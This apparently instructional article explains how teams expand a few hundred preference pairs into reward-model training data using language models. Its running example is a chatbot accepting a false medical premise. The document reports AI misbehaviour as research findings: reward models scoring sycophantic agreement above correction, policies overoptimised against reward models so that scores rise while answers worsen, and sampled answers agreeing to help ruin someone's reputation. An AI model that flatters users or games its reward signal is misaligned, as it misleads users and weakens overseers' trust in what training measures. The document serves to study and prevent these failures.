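# Expanding small sets of preference examples with language models to train reward models

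## Reward models and the shortage of preference examples

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which should be higher for better answers. Developers build one when they want a language model to answer better but cannot write down a rule for what "better" means. Instead, they collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one of which somebody has marked as better (the chosen answer) and the other as worse (the rejected answer). Training adjusts the reward model until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. Some authors call a model trained this way a preference model.

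People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an expert answer themselves, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). But published reward models have been trained on tens of thousands of comparisons or more. A team with a new requirement may have only a few hundred, and such teams now use language models to generate the rest.

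Suppose a team has 300 hand-written preference pairs, all targeting chatbots' tendency to accept a user's false premise. In one pair, the prompt is "How many days of antibiotics do I need to get rid of the flu?" The chosen answer reads: "Antibiotics won't get rid of the flu. They act on bacteria, and flu is a virus. Most people recover with rest and fluids; if you are at high risk or getting worse, ask a doctor about antiviral drugs." The rejected answer reads: "Most courses run five to seven days. Take every dose, even once you feel better." The rejected answer is brisk and sounds responsible, so a hurried reader could easily prefer it.

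The team's preference has support from linguists, who argue that a question with a false presupposition has no direct answer, so the adequate reply is to negate the presupposition. *CREPE* (2022), a benchmark of questions from real information-seekers, adopts this argument. Chatbots often fail to negate false presuppositions. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) built questions around some 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. Reasoning models of late 2025 left 26–42% of the false presuppositions unchallenged. A language model wrote most of the questions and a language model judged the replies, though the judge closely matched the majority view of three human annotators on a sample of 397.

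### From comparisons to scores

The usual bridge from pairs to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

and r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a wide gap gives one close to 0 or 1. Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

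loss = −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If a half-trained reward model scores the correction in the flu pair at 1.2 and the compliant answer at 0.4, the gap is 0.8, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. With the two scores swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Each training step pushes the gap wider in proportion to one minus the probability, which is 0.31 when the order is right and 0.69 when it is wrong. Once the gap reaches 3, the loss is 0.05 and the pair has almost no further effect.

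Only the difference between the two responses' scores matters. Adding 10 to both scores, or any other amount that depends only on the prompt, doesn't change that difference. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and the data provide no basis for comparing scores across prompts.

### What developers do with the scores

Developers use these scores to select among answers from a language model, called the policy, or to train it. The simplest use, best-of-N, leaves the policy's weights unchanged. Developers sample N answers to the same prompt, for example 16, score them all and show the user only the highest-scoring one.

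Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained summarisers this way at OpenAI. The quantity they maximised was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

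where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy in training and π_ref the policy as it stood before. The second term is a penalty on drift. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets its price. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model learned. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries.

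Stiennon and colleagues built a scalar reward model, which is a language model with an added layer that outputs one number. A generative reward model writes a verdict instead. In the version that *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes, the model receives instructions, the prompt and both answers, then writes an explanation and finishes with "A" or "B". Each answer's score is the log-probability of its letter. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, report that generative models typically beat scalar ones with the same base model in some reasoning tasks, especially in best-of-N, but usually take longer to produce a score. They also find that many reward models, especially scalar ones, become unreliable on unfamiliar subjects or levels of difficulty.

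Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. For any reward function, the policy that maximises the penalised reward has a known form: π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Rafailov and colleagues turned this round to express the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β · ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x

The last term takes a lot of computation to calculate, but it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, which uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on preference pairs. The policy implicitly defines the reward, scoring an answer by how much more likely training has made it.

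Implicit reward models are convenient, but in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that they relied more on the particular words of an answer than scalar reward models did. The researchers trained both kinds on the same pairs, starting from the same six language models. The implicit models tended to do worse than the scalar ones on paraphrased or translated test answers, but did about as well on mathematics and code.

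### Shortcuts and overoptimisation

A preference pair records which answer was preferred but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the reward model has to compensate by aggregating patterns over many similar pairs. If the better answers in the data are also longer, length predicts the label too. A feature that correlates with preferred answers in the data but does not make them better is called a shortcut. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting and markers of confidence among the common shortcuts.

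Stiennon and colleagues found that their own reward model was biased toward longer summaries. They had people make small edits that improved summaries. When an edit also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

For the flu pair, the worrying shortcut is agreement with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) added a user's mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions, then sampled 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. They scored all the answers with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score.

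A shortcut does limited harm while the reward model only ranks ordinary answers. It does more harm when a policy is optimised for high scores, because optimisation favours answers that score higher than their quality warrants. Overoptimisation is the stage at which scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Stiennon and colleagues optimised their policies that far, and the scores became anti-correlated with human preference. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's plainer account of the same project, gives an example. A 28-year-old had asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics, and the summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

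Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the whole curve. Human labels at every point would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for the human labellers and smaller reward models learned from its labels. Under best-of-N the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are fitted constants (this β has nothing to do with the penalty above). The gold score climbs, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Reinforcement learning gave a similar hump, with log d in place of the second d. DPO offers no escape: *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and its relatives, and finds that smaller models lean harder on simple features such as length.

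Selection also amplifies whatever the reward model has learned, good or bad. Shapira and colleagues split their prompts by whether answers that endorsed the user's view or answers that corrected it scored higher on average. As N grew, best-of-N made the policy more sycophantic on prompts where endorsement scored higher and less sycophantic on prompts where correction did.

### Why a few hundred pairs are not enough

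Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size they tried did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but training on the same data four times did not. Their models belonged to the GPT-3 family, and the threshold may not hold for newer ones. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained more recent models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A single smooth curve fits their results closely over the whole range, which suggests that these models have no such threshold, at least above 600 comparisons.

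The curve is a slow one, though. Aouad and colleagues prove that, if the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, the gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality, K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is a candidate reply to a new prompt. p is a rough proxy for how far comparisons on one prompt carry over to another. With the illustration's 300 pairs and an invented p of 0.01, the data term is ln 7, or 1.95, and the ceiling is about 2.0σ. Best-of-18 already reaches a divergence of 1.95, so drawing more than 18 answers cannot raise the ceiling. With 30,000 comparisons, a hundred times as many, the ceiling would be about 3.6σ, which is less than double. Even that assumes the new comparisons carry real information about what people prefer,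 which generated pairs may not.

The small number of examples is only part of the difficulty. In the illustration, every one of the 300 prompts contains a false premise, and every chosen answer contradicts the user. A reward model that only scored contradiction would get all 300 pairs right. Best-of-N would then select answers that contradict users who are correct, and adding 30,000 more pairs of the same kind would not prevent this. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same preference data, whatever the sample size.

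A team also cannot solve this simply by penalising the shortcut it has noticed. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty during reinforcement learning, answers became shorter but overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions dropped. The extra pairs must separate the quality the team wants from the features that happen to accompany it in the old pairs.

### What a language model can supply

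A language model can write new prompts, write new answers or decide which answer is better, and a team can use it for any of these jobs while doing the others itself. The generator is the model that writes prompts or answers. A judge is a language model that picks the better of two answers or checks whether an existing label is right. Seed examples are the hand-written or hand-checked examples the generator works from, and a pair is synthetic if its prompt, its answers or its label came from a language model. Generated prompts may all resemble the seeds. Generated answers may introduce a new shortcut if the good ones share a style that the bad ones lack. A judge's mistakes add label noise, which is the share of pairs in which the worse answer is labeled as better.

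Language models have gradually taken over much of the work of producing preference examples. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace learning from pairwise preferences to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011. In the summarisation work of 2020, Reddit users had written the posts and hired labellers made the 64,832 comparisons, but language models had already written many of the summaries. Rafailov and colleagues describe work in which language models also do the labelling, and people contribute only a written rubric. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trains on 26 million pairs curated by people and AI together. *GFRIEND* (2025) instead expands a small preference set by sampling many chains of reasoning, and reports results comparable to training on large datasets. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) synthesises pairs in a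 language model's internal representations instead of as text, because human pairs are so expensive to collect.

The team in the illustration divides its 300 pairs before it generates anything. It gives 120 to the generator as seed examples. It uses another 60 to calibrate the judge, comparing the judge's verdicts with the hand-written labels before trusting it on unlabeled pairs. It keeps the last 120 as a sealed test set and never gives them to the generator, the judge or the filters. Otherwise, near-copies of test pairs could get into the training data and make the reward model look better than it is. The drawback is that 180 of the 300 hand-written pairs, or 60%, can't be used as seed examples.

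## Preparing the hand-written examples and generating new prompts

A generator copies whatever its seed examples have in common, including features that were not meant to be part of the preference. Every prompt in the illustration has a false premise, so a generator given only those seeds will mostly write more prompts with false premises. The team has to make the examples more varied by hand before generating new prompts.

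### What the seeds need to contain

Some seeds should be clear cases like the flu question, where anyone who knows the facts would choose the same answer. About as many should be cases where the usual preference reverses. "How many days of antibiotics do I need to get rid of strep throat?" looks like the flu question, but its premise is true, because bacteria cause strep throat. The better answer gives the usual length of a course, and the worse one states that antibiotics don't work on sore throats. With equal numbers of both kinds, a reward model that only favored answers contradicting the user's premise would do no better than chance on these seeds.

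Borderline cases show where the preference changes. Viruses cause most acute bronchitis, but doctors sometimes prescribe antibiotics to patients at high risk of complications. The better answer to the same question about bronchitis therefore explains that most people don't need antibiotics and when a doctor might prescribe them. Without seed examples like this, a generator may well produce only premises that are plainly true or plainly absurd.

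The seeds also need a written rule, such as: "If the question depends on something false, prefer the answer that corrects it. If the premise is true, prefer the answer that helps. If it is partly true, prefer the answer that explains which part." If the rule is specific enough, the generator and the judge can apply it to subjects that no seed covers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave their judge a five-point scale that adds points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The compliant flu answer could earn several of those points because it is relevant, clear and direct.

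The case for reversed and borderline seeds rests on this reasoning, not on an experiment comparing seed sets with and without them. *Self-Instruct* (2022), by Wang, Kordi and colleagues, offers some indirect support. When they asked GPT-3 to write inputs for classification tasks, it tended to write inputs that fit one label. For example, it usually wrote grammatical sentences for a task about detecting grammatical errors. They addressed this by having the model produce the possible labels first and then an input for each. The team can do the same with premises by specifying a true, false or partly true premise before the generator writes the question.

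In the illustration, the team keeps 48 of its 120 seeds as they are, rewrites 48 so that the premise is true, and makes the other 24 borderline. It rewrites the calibration and test pairs in the same proportions. (These numbers are invented, like the rest of the illustration.)

### Why the split comes first

If the team had generated prompts first and divided them afterwards, variants of the same seed would have ended up in both the training and test sets. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, warns that in the worst case the test set consists mostly of variants of training examples. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) calls this synthesis leakage. Teams can make the same mistake when they set aside part of the training data for tuning. *Leakage-Controlled Structure-Preserving Augmentation and Template-Aware Evaluation for Bangla Symptom-Based Disease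 Prediction* (2026) recommends keeping all items derived from one original together, so the team has to record which seed each new prompt came from.

Filtering after the fact is a poor substitute because it can miss most reworded test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found many, but no single standard method for removing test questions from training data removed more than 6.5% of the pairs of test questions and matching training items.

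Their training experiments are less reassuring for anyone relying on a split. They trained Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half. Training on texts that only resembled the questions barely changed accuracy. Scores on a related benchmark also stayed flat, but that comparison is weak because Olmo 3 was close to guessing there. The effect on unseen items also appeared on two other benchmarks, though it was smaller.

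The illustration's sealed test set is much like the unseen half of MuSR. The people who wrote the seeds also wrote the test set, for the same purpose and probably in the same style. Splitting early keeps copies of the test pairs out of training, but a reward model can still improve on the sealed set by learning how this team writes its examples. A few test pairs by other writers would help show whether an improvement comes from learning the team's style.

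### The generation loop

Most current methods for generating prompts descend from *Self-Instruct*. Wang and colleagues started with 175 hand-written tasks and repeated four steps:

1. Draw eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and put them in the model's context.
2. Ask the model for new instructions.
3. Discard any that overlap too much with an instruction already in the pool, that mention things like images, or that are too long or too short.
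4. Return the survivors to the pool, where later rounds can draw on them.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions, about 300 per seed. One of the researchers then checked 200 of them, each with one generated input and output. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the output was acceptable in only 58%, and all three parts were valid in 54%. GPT-3 was therefore much better at generating prompts than good answers. It had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so a current model should make fewer errors.

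Yuan and colleagues used the loop to make preference pairs, with the same mix of six human and two generated examples and the same kinds of filter. A fixed model wrote the prompts, and the model being trained wrote four answers to each and scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a pair. The first round added 3,964 pairs and the second added 6,942.

By 2025 developers had changed most parts of the loop but kept many of the original filters. *SeRL* (2025) keeps the overlap limit, the banned words and a length limit of 3 to 150 words. It also samples several answers to each instruction and drops the instruction if they agree too often, which it treats as a sign that the instruction is too easy, or too rarely, which it treats as a sign that it is too hard. This makes sense for mathematics, but answers to the flu question might all agree because they accept its false premise,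 and the filter would then remove a prompt the team particularly wants. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) replaces some of the seeds during the process with generated instructions, which it selects using training logs.

In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) made the generator plan each prompt before writing it. They sorted about 4,000 seed prompts into eight categories, because mixing a storytelling prompt with a coding prompt can produce something unnatural. In each call, the generator received two prompts from one category and listed what they had in common before planning and writing a new one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 preference pairs built from these new prompts. The model averaged 53.9 on two instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 47.4 with ordinary *Self-Instruct* prompts and 46.8 with prompts from real users.

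An extra filter raised the score from 53.9 to 54.7. For each pair of seeds, Yu and colleagues generated 32 prompts, scored several answers to each with an existing reward model, and kept the prompt whose worst answer scored highest. This favours prompts that rarely draw a bad answer, so a team training a new reward model should be wary of copying it. The team in the illustration, for example, is looking for prompts that often draw bad answers. The benchmark gains were also measured on policies, so they do not show that the same prompts would make a better reward model.

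### Removing near-copies

*Self-Instruct* used ROUGE-L to measure overlap between instructions. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts and compares its length with the lengths of the texts. A new instruction had to score below 0.7 against everything in the pool. The flu question and the strep throat question each have 14 words and share the first 12, so their ROUGE-L score is 12/14, or 0.86. If the flu question is in the pool, the filter rejects the strep throat question. But it accepts "Will a week of amoxicillin clear up my influenza?", which shares only the word "of" with the flu question, even though it contains the same mistake.

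Recent pipelines have run into both problems. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset of model-written prompts for image generators, avoids word overlap because such prompts often share a template but differ in an important detail. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a method for teaching models to verify claims by asking questions, filters its training claims by word overlap, then adds a second step to catch the paraphrases this misses. Both turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two point in the same direction. *Fine-T2I* removes prompts with a similarity above 0.8, and *DecomposeRL* removes claims at 0.70 or more. Different embedding models spread texts out differently, so these thresholds are not interchangeable, and a team has to look at pairs on either side of its own.

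Two questions can still have similar embeddings when one reverses the other's meaning. Spiesberger and colleagues examined pairs of programming problems with a similarity above 0.8 and found that only 60–85% were duplicates. *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025) therefore uses similarity only to flag suspicious pairs, and a language model then checks whether the two tasks are functionally the same. For the illustration, a suitable test is whether one answer would be right for both questions. This test would keep the strep throat question and remove the influenza paraphrase.

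Generating fewer copies in the first place also helps. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) shows the generator the questions already accepted from the same textbook chapter and forbids new ones that can be solved with the same reasoning steps. It still runs an embedding filter afterwards. For teams that generate prompts in batches over weeks, *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, keeps its index of embeddings on disk so that a new batch does not repeat prompts from earlier ones.

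*DecomposeRL* also compares its training claims with the held-out set and removes close matches. The team in the illustration has ruled this out because no filter may use its sealed pairs. The team can instead run the comparison after training and report accuracy with and without the test prompts that have a close match.

### Seeds, personas and taxonomies

Removing copies cannot add subjects that the generator never wrote about. The simplest way to add variety is to show the generator a different combination of seeds each time. This keeps new prompts close to what the team cares about, but if none of the 120 seeds concerns tax law, few of the new prompts will either. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin et al., 2026) describes the general problem that a model sampling freely clusters around typical cases and misses unusual ones.

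A second option is to give the generator a persona, a short description of the imagined person asking. *FALCON* (2026), which generates questions about databases, mixes ordinary personas such as a software engineer with odd ones such as "an indie tabletop racing game designer". *Persona Generators* (2026) aims to cover the whole range of possible traits and opinions instead of imitating typical people.

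Personas can make a generator's output more varied but still leave it less varied than human writing. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), which generates harmful online comments for testing, found that every generator it tried produced more varied comments with personas than without. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, found that two sets of persona-based prompts were less varied than two human-written sets on all five of their measures. They also had models answer 100 creative-writing prompts in different personas. A job title alone produced about as much variety as a detailed description, so long biographies are probably unnecessary.

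Making prompts more varied can also introduce errors. Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, had six language models turn structured car searches into ordinary queries, then trained small models to recover the search from the query. Adding personality traits to the generators' prompt improved the small models' F1 score by 1.1 to 2.1 points in matched comparisons. But some generated queries didn't match the original search. Among 927 queries that every small model got wrong, a panel of language models attributed 37% of the failures to the generator, most often because it had dropped a condition such as a price limit. The rate across all queries may be much lower, because the 37% covers only these failures.

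In the flu example, the equivalent error would be a prompt in which a worried parent asks how to treat a child's flu but never mentions antibiotics. Without the false premise, there is no reason to prefer an answer that corrects it. The team needs to check that each generated prompt still has the kind of premise it asked for before anyone writes answers.

Even with personas, the generated car queries were also much longer than real ones. They averaged 17.6 words, while queries from the site's users averaged 4.8, and almost half of the real queries had one or two words. People probably write more to a chatbot than to a car search, but some will still type "antibiotics flu how long", so the team should ask for some prompts in that form.

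A taxonomy, a tree of topics and subtopics, addresses coverage more directly. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese preference dataset from 724 entries in the official catalogue of university subjects, without seed prompts. For each subject, a language model listed types of question, refined their descriptions and wrote a prompt for each. It then checked that the prompt was complete, since models sometimes ask for a summary of an article they haven't supplied. Another check caught requests that a language model cannot carry out. GPT-4 produced 27,715 prompts this way, and DeepSeek-V2 produced 50,929. The two sets were spread across the disciplines in similar proportions, so the taxonomy seems to control the dataset's topics.

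Jin and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 19,840 of the GPT-4 prompts, paired with GPT-4's answers. These models usually scored higher than the same models trained on an existing Chinese dataset more than 180 times as large. The datasets differ in their answers as well as their prompts, so it is hard to know how much the taxonomy contributed to the improvement. The researchers also say the reasons for the improvement are poorly understood.

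A university catalogue lists pharmacy and law, but it has no branch for remedies that don't work or laws that don't exist, so the team in the illustration would want to combine it with a second tree of the ways a premise can be false. The team would also need to attend to the style of the prompts, because the *TaP* prompts average 379 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than a person with flu is likely to type.

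A language model can draw up the taxonomy, but it leaves gaps. Davidson and colleagues had a model propose subtopics repeatedly and then criticise its own list. The result covered about three quarters of the topics in expert-written taxonomies, compared with about half from a single attempt. If a branch is missing, the team will have no prompts on that subject, however many it generates. Within a branch, prompts requested separately grow more and more alike. Asking for several at once, or showing the generator its earlier attempts, counters this. In the team's experiments, a detailed taxonomy alone and varied prompts alone each did poorly on some tasks, while the two together improved results on every dataset. However, they were training a small model to answer questions, and reward models may behave differently.

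### How much the new prompts are worth

In the illustration, each call to the generator includes one lead seed, a topic and sometimes a persona. Other examples appear in the context only to show the format. The 120 seeds yield 4,000 prompts, and 2,400 remain after filtering out near-copies and prompts that fail the premise checks, an average of 20 per seed. When a generated prompt later serves as a lead seed, the new prompts are labeled with the original seed it came from, so every prompt belongs to one of 120 families.

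Prompts in a family resemble one another, so 2,400 of them carry less information than 2,400 unrelated prompts would. Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview 20 people in each of 120 villages. They use a correction called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where m is the number of items in each family and ρ is the correlation between items in the same family. If ρ is 0.2, an invented figure, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. Dividing 2,400 by 4.8 gives 500, so the new prompts carry about as much information as 500 independent ones.

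The formula also limits how much generating more prompts can help. A family of any size counts as at most 1/ρ independent prompts, which is 5 here, or 600 across all 120 families. Doubling the prompts per seed to 40 would raise the effective number only from 500 to 545. Spreading the original 2,400 prompts over 240 seeds, ten from each, would raise it to 857. With the original 120 seeds and 20 prompts per seed, lowering the correlation to 0.1, perhaps with a better taxonomy, would raise it to 828.

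The same correction can be large for language models' output. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies it to models that rate the same item ten times. Depending on the model and the instructions, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Repeated ratings of one item should be more alike than different prompts from one seed, so these figures are of little help in choosing ρ for prompts.

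The formula is only a rough guide for training data, because it describes how precisely a sample estimates an average, which is a different task from training a reward model. A paraphrase that adds almost nothing to such an estimate might still help the reward model learn to ignore wording. The team also has to guess ρ at first, but can later estimate it by checking whether the reward model is more likely to make an error on one prompt when it has made an error on another from the same seed.

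## Generating better and worse answers

The team in the illustration now has 2,400 prompts and needs a better and a worse answer to each. It could sample two answers from one model and ask a judge to choose, but two samples from the same prompt are often about equally good. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user wants help ruining someone's reputation. Both sampled answers agree to help, yet the judge prefers one by 58% to 42%. With many pairs like that, label noise can obscure the preference.

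Several methods avoid this by deliberately creating a gap in quality, so that one answer is probably better before any judge sees the pair. A wide gap makes the label more likely to be correct, but it also makes the pair easier to rank, and the answers may differ in ways unrelated to quality. It also matters whether the answers are on-policy, meaning that the policy would plausibly write them, because the reward model will have to score the policy's answers.

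### Taking the best and worst of many samples

Best-of-N keeps the top answer and throws the others away. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, kept the bottom answer as well:

1. Train a first reward model on the existing preference pairs.
2. Sample N answers to each new prompt from the policy.
3. Use the first reward model to find the best and the worst, and make them a pair.
4. Train a second reward model on old and new pairs in equal numbers.

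They set N to 64. Their first model compared two answers at a time, so they ran a knockout tournament in which winners met winners and losers met losers until one of each remained. The table gives their results on summaries of Reddit posts. Accuracy is the share of held-out human comparisons that the reward model gets right. The win rate is how often the answer the reward model picks from 64 samples beats a single sample, according to a separate preference model.

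| Training data | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human pairs | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus pairs of two samples ordered by the first model | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus pairs of the best sample and a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus pairs of the best and worst samples | 72.5% | 90.4% |

With two samples, the first model has to label every pair, including those it can't tell apart, and the second model gets slightly worse. Taking the best and worst of 64 samples avoids most of these close pairs. Across Pace and colleagues' datasets, the method raised accuracy by up to about 2.3 points, while doubling the human data typically adds about one. They suggest the difference arises because the new pairs are on-policy, whereas the human pairs compare answers that the policy would rarely write.

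They also prove that if the first model's preference probabilities are never wrong by more than ε, then with enough samples the answer it ranks best is truly preferred to the one it ranks worst with probability at least 1 − 2ε, or 80% for ε = 0.1. (The proof also assumes that the policy can produce at least one pair in which the better answer is certain to win.) But the error limit has to hold for every possible pair, including the strangest ones among the samples, where a reward model with a shortcut is most likely to exceed it. If the first model favours agreement with the user, it will label the most agreeable of 64 answers to the flu question as chosen. If all 64 accept the false premise, the pair can't teach the reward model to favour correcting it.

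Pace and colleagues saw no sign of such overoptimisation with N up to 64. However, they trained their first model on half of a large human dataset, and their gains were larger when that model was more accurate. The team in the illustration has 120 seeds, so its first model would be much less reliable.

### Asking for a good answer and a bad one

Yang and colleagues created preference pairs without a first reward model. They gave the same language model two versions of each prompt, for example one asking for a harmless response and one asking for a harmful response, and labelled the answer to the favourable version as chosen. They kept the rest of the wording nearly identical so that the answers wouldn't differ in other ways. They wrote 16 pairs of contrasting phrases for harmlessness, drawing one pair at random each time, and used a single pair for helpfulness.

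They then used 2,000 human-labelled pairs to compare the resulting reward models with ones trained on ordinary samples that a judge had labelled. When a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model wrote the data, opposite instructions gave 64.4% accuracy on helpfulness, against 60.6% for the judge's labels. On harmlessness, opposite instructions gave 52.4%, only just above chance, against 35.6% for the judge's labels. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the advantage on helpfulness shrank to half a percentage point.

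The labels are reliable only if the model follows both instructions. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that the model may misunderstand them, and that sampling is random, so the "good" answer is not always better. Yang and colleagues tested whether the language model could correct the labels by having it judge the same answers again, then training new policies on its labels. At 7 billion parameters, relabelling made the policies much worse, and GPT-4 preferred those trained on the original labels in 76–89% of comparisons, depending on the task. At 30 billion, it preferred them in only 36–55%. Models have improved much since LLaMA, so relabelling is probably worth trying now.

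Even when the instructions for the better and worse answers are matched, the answers may differ in length and tone as well as helpfulness. A model asked to be unhelpful may write one curt line, while a model asked to be helpful writes three paragraphs and a friendly closing. The rejected answers are also less realistic, since few policies in use would write badly on purpose. A reward model may learn to spot deliberately bad answers and still be poor at ranking two plausible attempts.

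### Pairing a stronger model with a weaker one

The gap can also come from using different models. In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) assumed that larger models write better answers than smaller ones, and that more and better examples in the context improve them further. In their method, ALMoST, five set-ups of LLaMA answered 10,000 generated prompts, and each answer was ranked solely by the set-up that produced it. The top set-up was a 30-billion-parameter model shown three carefully written conversations, and the bottom one was a 7-billion-parameter model shown a single conversation.

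Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this ranking is often wrong. They discarded answers with phrases such as "I don't know", then kept only the pairs that another reward model ranked the same way. They had trained that model on 20,000 pairs from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. About 13,000 pairs remained, and a reward model trained on them chose the correct answer for 76% of 221 test items about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

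Length is a particular problem here because the top set-up's example conversations were deliberately longer. Kim and colleagues kept a pair if the chosen answer was longer than the rejected one, or longer than M − S/2, where M is the mean length of the answers and S is the standard deviation. They say this avoids a length bias, but the rule removes only pairs whose chosen answer is no longer than the rejected one, so it can only increase the proportion of pairs in which the longer answer is chosen.

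The stronger model does not have to be very strong. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took chosen answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on these pairs, although it was already about as capable as the 3-billion model, or more so. Across 11 benchmarks, the trained model matched Tülu 3, an open model with the same starting point. Tülu 3's developers had used models of around 70 billion parameters to write answers and had spent about $10,000 on having GPT-4o score them.

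A smaller experiment helps explain why this works. Geng and colleagues took a model that used 5.9 bold headings per answer on average. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the average to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. When both answers had three headings, the average barely changed. Preference training can therefore exaggerate whatever difference separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones, far beyond anything in the examples. This helps if the chosen answers are better, but if they differ only in something like the number of headings, training can exaggerate that instead.

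These experiments trained policies with DPO, so they do not measure a separate reward model. But DPO uses the same kind of loss as a scalar reward model, so a reward model would presumably learn the same differences. For the flu question, the larger model may only write more fluent advice about antibiotics. If neither model corrects the premise, the label does not reflect the preference the team wants to teach. The answers are also off-policy unless one of the two models is the policy being trained.

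### Fixing the preference before writing the answer

In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) generated the two answers one after the other. They sampled the first answer in the ordinary way, then fixed the preference label by choosing whether the second should be better or worse. They showed the model the first answer and a list of defined aspects, such as relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. The model picked a few of these and wrote a second answer that was better or worse on them, to match the label.

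The table below shows the accuracy of one small reward model, Gemini-Nano-1, on human-rated test pairs after training on human pairs alone or on a mix of human and synthetic pairs.

| Synthetic pairs added | Question answering | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 74.6% |
| Ordinary samples labelled by a judge | 61.3% | 73.8% |
| Best and worst of many samples | 60.9% | 75.0% |
| Opposite instructions | 64.1% | 76.6% |
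| Preference fixed first | 68.0% | 77.3% |

The named aspects seem to matter. When Shen and colleagues replaced them with general words such as "good" and "bad", accuracy on question answering fell to 63.7%, the same as with human pairs alone. However, the generator also saw source passages and a human-written reference answer for each question, so a team without such references may gain less.

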